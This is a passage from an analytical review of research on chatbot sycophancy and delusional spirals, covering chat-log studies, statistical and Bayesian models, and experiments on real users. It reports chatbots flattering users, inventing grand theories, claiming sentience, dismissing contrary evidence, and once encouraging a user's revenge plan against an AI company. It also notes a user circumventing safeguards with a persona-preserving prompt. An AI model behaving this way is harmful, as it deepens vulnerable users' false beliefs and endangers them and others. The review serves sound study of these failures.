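According to the researchers' summaries, neither the user nor the chatbot led in every log. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot invented a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. Another user came to believe they could see into the future because the chatbot had explained some physics wrongly. When a third talked about cosmology after discussing sexual trauma, the chatbot did little more than echo the user's statements.

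In the log that looks most like persuasion, a user brought the chatbot evidence against its claims about AI sentience, including articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger for having found something others wanted to suppress. But this user also believed the chatbot was being tormented, so it may have been defending the user's belief as much as promoting its own claims.

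### How the researchers labelled the messages

The team read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels with written definitions. Some apply to the user's messages, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and some to the chatbot's, such as claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. The researchers counted a score of at least 7 as a yes, but required at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

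To check the labels, three members of the team independently judged each of 560 messages. Gemini agreed with their majority verdict 77.9 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.613 among the human raters, so Gemini agreed with the majority almost as well as the raters agreed with each other.

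However, Gemini mostly erred by applying too many labels. It missed only 8 of the 191 labels that the human majority accepted, but it applied 116 that they rejected. Half of the sample consisted of messages Gemini had already flagged. In the other half, which the researchers drew at random, people confirmed only 19 of its 49 labels. The published rates are therefore probably too high, at least for some codes.

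Moore and colleagues report that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 per cent. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4 per cent of their messages, and users did so in 15.5 per cent of theirs. These figures are averages of the 19 users' individual rates, which keeps one very long log, with almost a third of all the messages, from dominating the result. The gap doesn't show that the chatbots led, because a chatbot's reply is often longer than the message it answers and has more room for a false claim.

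### What counts as sycophancy

The preprint puts the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at more than 80 per cent in its introduction and more than 70 per cent in its results. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give only the lower figure in their summary of the conference version. Both figures combine six codes that describe quite different behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that chatbots harmed people by agreeing with them.

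| Code | What it covers | Does it add a claim? | Share of chatbot messages | Gemini's labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | Praise, encouragement, reassurance | Usually not | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Grand significance | The user or idea has historic, cosmic or spiritual importance | Yes | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Reflective summary | Restating what the user said | No | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
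| Unique bond | The chatbot understands the user as no one else does | Yes | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Admiration by others | Other people respect the user, or will | Yes | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Dismissing counter-evidence | Explaining away facts that contradict the story | Yes | 2.7% | No labels in the sample |

A chatbot that summarises or praises what the user wrote is following the user. It may be making a claim the user never made when it says that an idea will change history, that no one else understands the user, that contrary evidence doesn't count, or that experts will soon admire the user. The preprint classifies the claim of a unique bond inconsistently, as sycophancy in the text but as a relationship code in its table of rates.

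The total doesn't depend much on these disputed codes, because positive affirmation alone accounts for 65 per cent of messages. But that code also covers ordinary encouragement, such as telling someone they are on the right track. Unlike Li and colleagues' test, it doesn't distinguish praise that came at the expense of accuracy or caution from other praise. Some of the 65 per cent is probably the politeness that any user receives.

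Between 37.5 and 51.5 per cent of chatbot messages received at least one of the four codes for adding claims. The upper figure assumes that no message received more than one of these codes. On those figures, chatbots contributed something of their own in a large share of replies.

The grand significance label is too unreliable to support that conclusion on its own. Gemini applied it to 13 messages, but human raters confirmed only 4, and the three raters never unanimously agreed that it applied. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12 per cent, though 13 messages are too few for a firm estimate. The label for claims of sentience is much more reliable, with 13 of 14 messages confirmed.

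The logs support the "agreement" explanation well if agreement includes flattery, but poorly if it means only endorsing what the user already believed. Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased a user's remark, extended it, and declared the result important. One user mused that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The judgement that the user's idea mattered to science came from the chatbot.

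The claims of sentience raise the same difficulty. The researchers classify them as delusional content, but a chatbot that says it is alive may be telling the user what they want to hear. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely as average to claim sentience within the next three messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, claims of sentience were 3.9 times as likely and romantic replies 7.4 times as likely. A chatbot that follows its user would behave this way. The ratios probably exaggerate the effect, though, because the average covers all the logs, including conversations with no romance.

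The researchers also found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after a non-romantic one. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for a very long time may be more likely to become intimate with the chatbot.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

To check the labels on crisis messages, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones, then looked at how the chatbot's replies in the next three messages had been labelled. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent. In 9.9 per cent it encouraged or helped with self-harm.

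Violent messages drew worse replies. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged or assisted it in 33.3 per cent. One passage of the preprint gives 17 per cent for encouragement, but this is probably the discouragement figure used by mistake, since Moore and colleagues give 33.3 per cent in their summary of the conference version.

Even the corrected figure is rough. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on Gemini's labels for the replies. In the general check, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that Gemini had labelled as assisting violence. The sample of users is also small for the number of messages, and only two of the 19 people sent five or more violent messages.

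In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and seek revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. In a single reply, the chatbot both agreed with his goal and introduced the idea of resurrecting her.

### Measuring influence in both directions

Counting messages shows how often each side endorsed a delusion, but not whether one side's endorsements made the other's more likely. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *The Dynamics of Delusion* with a statistical model of the same 19 people's logs. They used the first study's labels, so any labeling errors affect both studies. For each message, they used only whether it endorsed a delusion.

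Their model has four paths of influence:

- The chatbot may influence the user, which they call reinforcement.
- The user may influence the chatbot, which they call mirroring.
- The user's earlier messages may influence the user's later ones, which they call entrenchment.
- The chatbot's earlier messages may influence its own later ones, which is self-consistency.

On each path, every delusional message adds to a running total that shrinks with each turn. A turn here means one message from whichever side is being influenced. The total at any turn is

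total now = e^(−λ) × (total before + new delusional messages)

where λ (lambda) sets how fast the influence fades. A half-life, the number of turns in which half of the influence disappears, is easier to picture, and it equals ln 2 / λ. The totals then enter a formula for the next message. For the user it is

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + b₁ × (total from the chatbot) + b₂ × (total from the user)

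and the formula for the chatbot has the same form. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure the strength of each path.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the published estimates and the effect of a single delusional message on later messages, calculated from those estimates.

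| Path | Coefficient | Half-life (turns) | Effect on the next message (log-odds) | Effect on the third message (log-odds) | Average influence across the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

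The user's influence on the chatbot is strong but brief. The coefficient of 5.68 overstates the effect on the chatbot's next reply, because the influence has already faded for one turn by then. A delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that this reply is delusional by about 3.5, and by the third reply the effect has almost vanished. The chatbot's influence on the user starts weaker, multiplying the odds by about 1.7, but fades more slowly.

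The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest average influence on its next reply because their effects last long enough to accumulate. If every earlier reply endorsed a delusion, the log-odds of the next reply endorsing one would rise by close to 4, compared with about 1.6 if every user message did.

The average influence was 1.09 log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 3. For the average user in the model, a chatbot message has about a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion when nobody has yet endorsed one in that conversation. The average influence raises that chance to about 19 per cent. In roughly a quarter of chatbot messages, the influence was above 2 log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than 7.

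The equivalent starting chance for a user's message is about 5 per cent. Its uncertainty range overlaps with the chatbot's, so the model doesn't show which side usually begins.

### Would the users have got there alone?

To test whether chatbots merely repeat their users' delusions, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on the user, so that a user's delusional messages depended only on the user's own history and an individual baseline. The reduced model fitted the logs much worse, by a margin far larger than chance would produce (χ² difference = 2,988, three degrees of freedom).

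This result means that a chatbot's past messages help predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own past messages. Economists call this Granger causality, but it doesn't establish cause. The subject of a conversation could raise both sides' rates. Someone who turns from asking about work to prophecy may be likely to write something delusional later, whatever the chatbot replies.

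Labelling errors could create the same impression. Gemini missed about one in five of the user messages people considered delusional. Suppose it misses one, the chatbot echoes the idea in a reply that Gemini flags, and the user then repeats it. Mehta and colleagues' model would attribute the repetition to the chatbot's influence, even though the user already held the belief. They acknowledge that the model treats the labels as free of error, so the test probably overstates the chatbot's influence, though by how much is unknown.

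The best evidence would come from an experiment that changes how the chatbot behaves and tracks what happens to users, but Mehta and colleagues note that deliberately drawing people into long delusional episodes would be unethical. Simulations can explore the feedback loop without that risk, but they have to assume how users respond.

### Self-consistency as a rival explanation

Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy as a combination of mirroring and reinforcement, and conclude that the chatbot's consistency with itself did more than either to sustain delusions. If they are right, asking whether agreement or persuasion caused the harms leaves out the largest influence in the logs. A chatbot that repeats its earlier claims isn't agreeing with the user, because it would keep repeating them after the user stopped believing them. It also isn't persuading in the narrow sense, because it adopted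 its position during the conversation.

To a user, the result might feel much like persuasion, since the chatbot keeps returning to one view and finding new reasons for it. It could still have started with agreement, if the chatbot first mirrored the user's idea and then stayed consistent with its own reply. A chatbot trained to agree less might avoid mirroring the idea, while one that could abandon its own mistakes might recover after doing so. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing for recovery separately, because existing tests mostly check whether a chatbot produces harmful replies in the first place.

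A tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies would explain why ChatGPT kept reassuring Allan Brooks while Gemini, which had no earlier replies, rejected his theory. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave in to Eugene Torres.

However, the label may exaggerate how much the chatbot was acting on its own. A user who types "go on" or asks for the next chapter of a mystical text hasn't endorsed a delusion, so the model gives that message no weight. If the chatbot then continues, the model attributes the reply to the chatbot's earlier messages, even though the user had just asked for it. Some of the measured self-consistency therefore probably comes from the chatbot following the user's requests.

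Some users also worked to keep the chatbot consistent. One asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into many conversations and kept refining it. The model doesn't capture this, because it resets every influence to zero at the start of each new conversation.

The logs also leave out some of the users' steering. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch each time the user edits a message or asks for another version of a reply. Moore and colleagues had to follow a single branch. If a user regenerated a cautious answer until a flattering one appeared, the log would make the flattery look unprompted.

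Researchers could test, without putting anyone at risk, whether a chatbot endorses a delusion because it follows the user or because it stays consistent with its own earlier replies. They could give it a real chat log with the user's messages intact but its own replies rewritten as sober ones. If it still endorsed the delusion, it would be following the user; otherwise, its earlier replies would have been largely responsible for the endorsement.

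### How far the findings extend

The 19 people in both studies volunteered or were referred because something had gone wrong, and a different 19 might have produced different coefficients. Of the messages whose model is known, 81 per cent were exchanged with GPT-4o and 11.8 per cent with GPT-5. The GPT-5 messages also showed sycophancy and delusions, but there were too few for Moore and colleagues to compare the models.

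Later work suggests that the behaviour isn't peculiar to GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) has newer chatbots respond to transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and compares their replies with the originals. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours characteristic of these spirals. However, the transcripts already contained the earlier chatbot's words, and the newer chatbots may have been staying consistent with them.

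*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses a larger collection of reports and finds similar beliefs. It covers 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others, and about 68 per cent of the cases involved ChatGPT. Among the 102 accounts that described delusions, the most common themes were a belief that the AI was conscious (46.1 per cent) and religious beliefs (17.6 per cent). This supports the finding that talk of sentience is central to many spirals. But these people selected themselves too, and short accounts can't show who said what first.

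### How users remember being drawn in

People who have come out of a delusional spiral can describe what the logs don't record, such as how much weight they gave the chatbot's opinion. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine of them for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Participants often began with practical tasks, such as coding or creative work, and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. Many described building a theory or technical project with the chatbot while it praised them, and some came to treat it as an "intellectual authority".

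Agreement from a chatbot could have a strong effect on users who consider it an expert. Praise from a friend who knows no physics is weak evidence that a theory is true, but these users would give the same praise from a chatbot more weight. A more capable chatbot could therefore do more harm without being more agreeable, because its approval is more convincing.

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster on the same interviews, quotes participants who clearly felt led. One said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity", and another said it played on a person's wish for discovery, visibility and validation. These descriptions suggest that the chatbot supplied the flattering idea, but that it was one the user already wanted to hear.

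The interviews add less independent support than they seem to, since Moore and colleagues say that many of the people whose logs they studied also gave interviews. The interviewees came from an online community for people with such experiences, where members may come to share an explanation of what happened to them. People also have some reason to remember being led into a belief that later humiliated them. Not all the interviewees said they were led, though, and one said, "I was just wrong."

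Participants also remembered rejecting the concerns of relatives and other people around them. The logs would show only what participants told the chatbot about those arguments, not how often someone outside the conversation tried to interrupt it.

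## Can agreement alone bring a person to believe something false?

In the chat logs, agreement occurs alongside romance, claims of sentience and the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, so the logs can't show what agreement does by itself. A formal model can, because its designers decide everything the chatbot can do. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that only supports what the user has just said, and counted how often the simulated user became certain of something false. Several experiments tested how real people respond to agreement, but only over a few minutes.

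### A chatbot with no position to promote

The model concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is that they are, but the user starts out thinking both answers equally likely. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 60 per cent of rounds.
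2. The chatbot looks up two facts that bear on the question. Each fact can favour either answer, but facts favour the true answer more often.
3. The chatbot decides what to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The next round then begins.

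Suppose a chatbot can report two facts, that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has just said she is worried about vaccines, a sycophantic reply either reports the allergic reaction or invents a study that did find a link. If she has just said she trusts vaccines, it reports the real study. In both cases the reply supports the view she already expressed, so the chatbot isn't persuading her in the narrow sense.

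In the simulations, each fact favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false answer with probability 2/5. If the false answer were in fact true, these probabilities would be reversed. A fact that favours the false answer is therefore 1.5 times as likely if that answer is right as if it is wrong, and Bayes' rule has the user multiply her odds by 1.5:

odds on the false answer = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

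Here n is the number of items she has heard for the false answer minus the number against it. From even odds, one net item raises her confidence in the false answer to 60 per cent, five raise it to 88 per cent and twelve to just over 99 per cent. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. Twelve net items is a modest number for 100 rounds, and each can be weak evidence.

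The spiral begins when an early item moves the user to 60 per cent confidence in a false view. She is then more likely to voice that view in the next round, which makes the chatbot more likely to support it. The same loop can also make her certain of the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to all of them. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, with a chance of about (2/3)¹², or 0.8 per cent, under the model's assumptions. The rate was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half of all conversations when every reply was. In the other half, the simulated user became certain of the truth.

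Another simulated chatbot made random claims regardless of what the user had said. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level, because its errors did not follow the user's own opinions. So in the model, agreement adds to the harm done by false information.

It is less clear how often real chatbots give such replies. Chandra and colleagues use a rough figure of 50 to 70 per cent from a test of leading models by Fanous and colleagues. That is probably too high for this purpose. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that the test counted sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases, but that the models gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent.

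### Why a more knowledgeable flatterer does more harm

The simulated chatbot is agreeable, but it also always picks the most convincing evidence available. Chandra and colleagues tested how much this matters by restricting it to true facts. The chatbot then can't support the false view when both of its facts favour the truth. It can present a fact that favours the false view 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40 per cent if it picked a fact at random.

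A chatbot that knew more facts would be stuck less often. Chandra and colleagues simulated only two facts, so the table's rows for other numbers are calculated from their model. Except for the figure in the bottom row, the final column is also calculated from their assumptions rather than taken from their simulations. The column covers the case where every reply is sycophantic and the user trusts the chatbot.

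| True facts to choose from | Chance that at least one favours the false view | Confidence in the false view above which replies tend to strengthen it | Users who become 99% sure of the false view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | 40% | None | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 71% | 15% |
| 5 | 92% | 54% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 50% | 49% |
| Free to invent | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When the chatbot has two facts to choose from, an undecided user tends to drift towards the truth, because the chatbot finds support more easily when she voices the true view than when she voices the false one. Above about 71 per cent confidence in the false view, she voices it so often that the drift reverses. Three facts in a row supporting the false view at the start would take her past that point. When the chatbot has ten facts to choose from, even the slightest lean towards the false view is enough to reverse the drift.

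In this model, truthfulness therefore protects the user only while the chatbot has few facts to choose from. With ten true facts, it misleads almost as many people as a chatbot that can make things up. Extra facts do no harm if the chatbot is impartial, since it misleads 0.8 per cent of users however many it has, and sycophancy does no harm if the chatbot has no choice of evidence. The two multiply each other's effect, which counts against treating validation as a matter of the chatbot's disposition alone.

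The extension probably exaggerates the danger for the most outlandish beliefs. It assumes that two in five facts support the false view, but far fewer would support someone's belief that they are a soul sent to wake others from a false reality. To support that belief, a chatbot would have to invent evidence or give far-fetched interpretations of ordinary events.

### Would honesty or a warning have been enough?

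Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common at every level of sycophancy. The rate still rose with sycophancy, however, and was significantly above the impartial baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has been warned about sycophancy. She knows exactly how a sycophantic reply is chosen but not how often the chatbot gives one, so she estimates both that frequency and the answer to her question as the conversation goes on. Spirals were much rarer for her, and their rate exceeded the baseline only when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, the sycophancy was frequent enough for her to detect.

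When the warned user talked to a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts, spirals exceeded the baseline at sycophancy levels of 20 per cent and above. This chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that could invent claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

The claim in the paper's title that even ideal Bayesians are at risk makes these results sound more alarming than they are. The first simulated user reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. If the warned user starts from even odds and has accurate expectations about the chatbot, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of something false to at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when there are many users,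 and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Even so, misplaced trust explains most of the difference between a risk of about one in a hundred and a risk of one in two.

Real people may not use a warning as well as the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it.

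### What the model leaves out

The simulated user starts by giving the false view a 50 per cent chance, but almost nobody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are the Son of Man. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals, and the effect is very large. In the model, a user who starts by giving the false view a 10 per cent chance becomes certain of it in only about one conversation in 4,400, even if the chatbot flatters her in every reply and freely makes things up. Because she rarely voices the false view, the chatbot mostly supports the truth.

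In this model, agreement can therefore turn a suspicion the person already takes seriously into a conviction, but it rarely makes an improbable idea plausible. That takes something else, such as an oncoming illness or a suggestion from the chatbot. An explanation based on agreement alone fits Michael Lines, who was already wondering whether he was the Son of Man, better than Allan Brooks, whose chatbot introduced the grand theory.

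The simulated user also has no other source of information. Suppose she also gets impartial facts from a newspaper or a sceptical friend, and gives each the same weight as one of the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot has two true facts to choose from, two outside facts per reply are enough to move even a convinced user back towards the truth on average. If it has ten, she needs about five. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate this, but judging from their numbers, cutting off friends and family, as Eugene Torres did, could make an agreeable chatbot much more dangerous.

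A user with doubts can also escape a false belief more easily in the model than in several of the reported cases. When the simulated user says that she may be wrong, the chatbot gives her evidence that she is wrong. ChatGPT reassured Brooks each time he asked for a reality check, so a chatbot that only agreed with him would have been easier for him to escape. But the unwarned user would recover slowly, since one piece of contrary evidence lowers her confidence only from 99.2 to 98.9 per cent, whereas Brooks stopped believing almost at once after Gemini's reply. He seems to have behaved more like the warned user, who discounts everything the chatbot has told her once she decides that it is unreliable.

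### Simulated conversations about paranoia

Chandra and colleagues' users and chatbots exchange abstract facts, not sentences. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, simulated conversations in ordinary language by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk for ten turns, one as a user and the other as a chatbot. The user always began by saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. The researchers varied the user's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing.

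A separate copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the user (a coefficient of 0.374), and the user's influence on the chatbot was somewhat stronger (0.450). Both estimates account for each side's tendency to stay at the level of paranoia it started with.

This is limited evidence that agreement can change a person's mind. The same model wrote both sides of the conversations and rated them, and its responses as a worried employee may not change as a person's beliefs would. The researchers also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so those chatbots did more than agree with the user. Dohnány and colleagues accept that their simulations reveal little about human thinking, and present them as evidence that a chatbot adapts to a user's paranoia in unhelpful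 ways.

Their account of who is vulnerable adds to Chandra and colleagues' model. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which researchers call jumping to conclusions. In the model's terms, they may give each item too much weight. A user who tripled her odds after each supporting item, rather than multiplying them by 1.5, would pass 99 per cent after five net items instead of twelve. Loneliness may also matter, because it leads to longer conversations and leaves fewer people to disagree. Two of the authors work in British mental health clinics, and they report similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

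### Being told that you were right

The largest published experiments on real people concern quarrels, not delusions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026), reports three preregistered studies of 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

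| Study | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" (scale of 1 to 7) | Change in willingness to repair the relationship (same scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures compare people who received a sycophantic reply with people who received a critical one. The participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. In an additional analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75 per cent of those who received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their letter, compared with 50 per cent of those who received a sycophantic one.

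The effects are large for such short exchanges, but the studies had no neutral condition. The results would look the same if agreement had no effect and criticism made people reconsider. The researchers left out a neutral reply partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also uncertain how many of the beliefs were false. The Reddit verdicts provide a rough standard of right and wrong for the imagined quarrels, but nobody judged the real ones. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes quarrels, partly to leave room for opinions to change. The live chats therefore show that a sycophantic chatbot leaves people surer of themselves than a critical one does, but they don't show that it made people believe something false.

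The studies are more informative about trust, on which the formal model depends heavily. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second study, endorsement had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective. People trusted a reply less when the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Many people thus seem to resemble the unwarned user, who mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial source, and labelling the source as an AI does not correct the mistake.

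### Praise or one-sided facts?

A flattering reply usually contains praise and also reasons for thinking that the user is right. Three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, help to separate the two. The 3,285 participants discussed political issues with chatbots that the researchers had told to validate or to challenge their views. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the designs:

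- In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked about gun control with GPT-4o. Some talked to a validating version, some to a challenging one, and some to one without special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.
- The second, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.
- The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers split the validating and challenging chatbots into versions that offered facts and versions that only agreed or disagreed.

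Talking with the validating chatbots made people more certain and their attitudes more extreme, while the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. In the third experiment, the change in attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. People also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

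This result is the most useful for deciding what "agreement" must include to change beliefs. Praise alone seems to do little to a political opinion. Selecting facts that favour the user's side does more, and Chandra and colleagues' chatbot also works by selecting facts. The user still sets the direction, so this is not persuasion in the narrow sense, but the chatbot needs supporting facts, as a persuader does. A model that finds better facts would probably harden opinions more, although Rathje and colleagues did not set out to test that.

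Political opinions are a limited guide to delusions, because a more extreme view on gun control is not necessarily false. In the third experiment, researchers also instructed the chatbots to validate or to challenge, so the experiment shows what effect sycophancy can have when prompted, not how sycophantic chatbots are by default.

### A puzzle with a right answer

Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a task in which participants could be plainly wrong, and included a chatbot without instructions to please. They first worked out what should happen if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own guess instead of from the world. Such examples turn up exactly as often as the user already expects, and evidence that she fully expects can't change her belief on average:

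average belief after the reply = belief before the reply

Each person keeps seeing examples that fit her own guess and grows more certain of it, even though the group's average belief stays the same. If everyone in a group starts by giving a false idea a 10 per cent chance, the average stays at 10 per cent, but in the long run one person in ten is sure the idea is true and the other nine are sure it is false.

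That is a far higher risk than the one in 4,400 that Chandra and colleagues' assumptions give for the same starting belief. Their chatbot always supports the view the user has just voiced, so it also defends the truth more firmly when she leans toward it. In both models, a flatterer can create certainty without adding knowledge, but their estimates of how many mildly doubtful users would end up deluded differ by a factor of several hundred. Neither model is precise enough to predict how often this happens in practice.

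The experiment used a classic puzzle. Batista and Griffiths showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence. The rule was simply that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences:

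- When it gave random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule.
- When it deliberately gave sequences that broke the person's guess, 14.1 per cent did.
- When it had instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, but none about sequences, 11.8 per cent did.
- When it deliberately gave sequences that fitted the person's guess, 8.4 per cent did.
- When it had no special instructions, 5.9 per cent did.

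The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences is large and unlikely to be chance, but the gap between it and the sequences chosen to contradict people is only just significant, on a one-sided test.

Discovery was no rarer with the chatbot told to be enthusiastic than with the ordinary one, which again suggests that the chatbot's choice of evidence matters rather than its warmth.

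Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and by 9.5 points with the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw contradictory sequences and by 56.8 points among those who saw random ones. The flattering chatbots added little confidence. They mainly kept people from finding out that they were wrong and losing confidence they should have lost. Of the people who saw random numbers, 16.1 per cent dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group, so the groups were no longer perfectly comparable by the end.

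Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task is abstract and that participants have little at stake in the answer. Every sequence also fitted the true rule, so nobody ended up with a belief far from the truth. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

### The experiment that found no link

The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues seems to contradict these results, because GPT-4o's sycophancy was unrelated to any change in opinion. The positions it held did change opinions, although the researchers told it only to maintain a position if that was tenable and did not instruct it to persuade. Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism has not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view on the 11-point scale, and people who heard that it has gone too far moved 0.38 points towards that one.

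The absence of a link is weak evidence, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations the researchers analysed lacked sycophancy. About three of the conversations in which GPT-4o had no assigned position lacked it.

Frantzi and colleagues estimated the effect of sycophancy at −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the plausible range runs from about −0.54 to +0.44. That range includes effects as large as the shift produced by the argument that feminism has gone too far, so the experiment can't distinguish a sycophancy effect of that size from none.

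The average is also a poor measure of sycophancy's effect, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone should push feminists one way and critics of feminism the other, and the two shifts would cancel out. Frantzi and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on people's starting opinions. A positive estimate would have meant that sycophancy drove people further apart, but the estimate was −0.13, with a standard error of 0.09. This is better evidence than the average that sycophancy did not harden people's opinions, though it relies on the same few conversations for comparison.

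Different definitions of sycophancy may explain more of the conflict. Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot avoided any real challenge to the person, including by softening its disagreement until it had no force. A chatbot could therefore count as sycophantic while arguing for the opposite view. The chatbot moved opinions most when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, and it brought in new facts or examples in 98 per cent of those conversations, compared with 73 per cent when it had no position. These are only associations, but they fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts change opinions while validation changes how people feel about the conversation.

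The size of the shifts shows that a polite chatbot can move people against their inclination. The argument that feminism has not gone far enough had a stronger effect on people who initially disagreed with it, the opposite of what agreement would produce. The study covers one model and one topic on which people may have felt some social pressure, so it is uncertain how far this generalises.

### From ten minutes to three hundred hours

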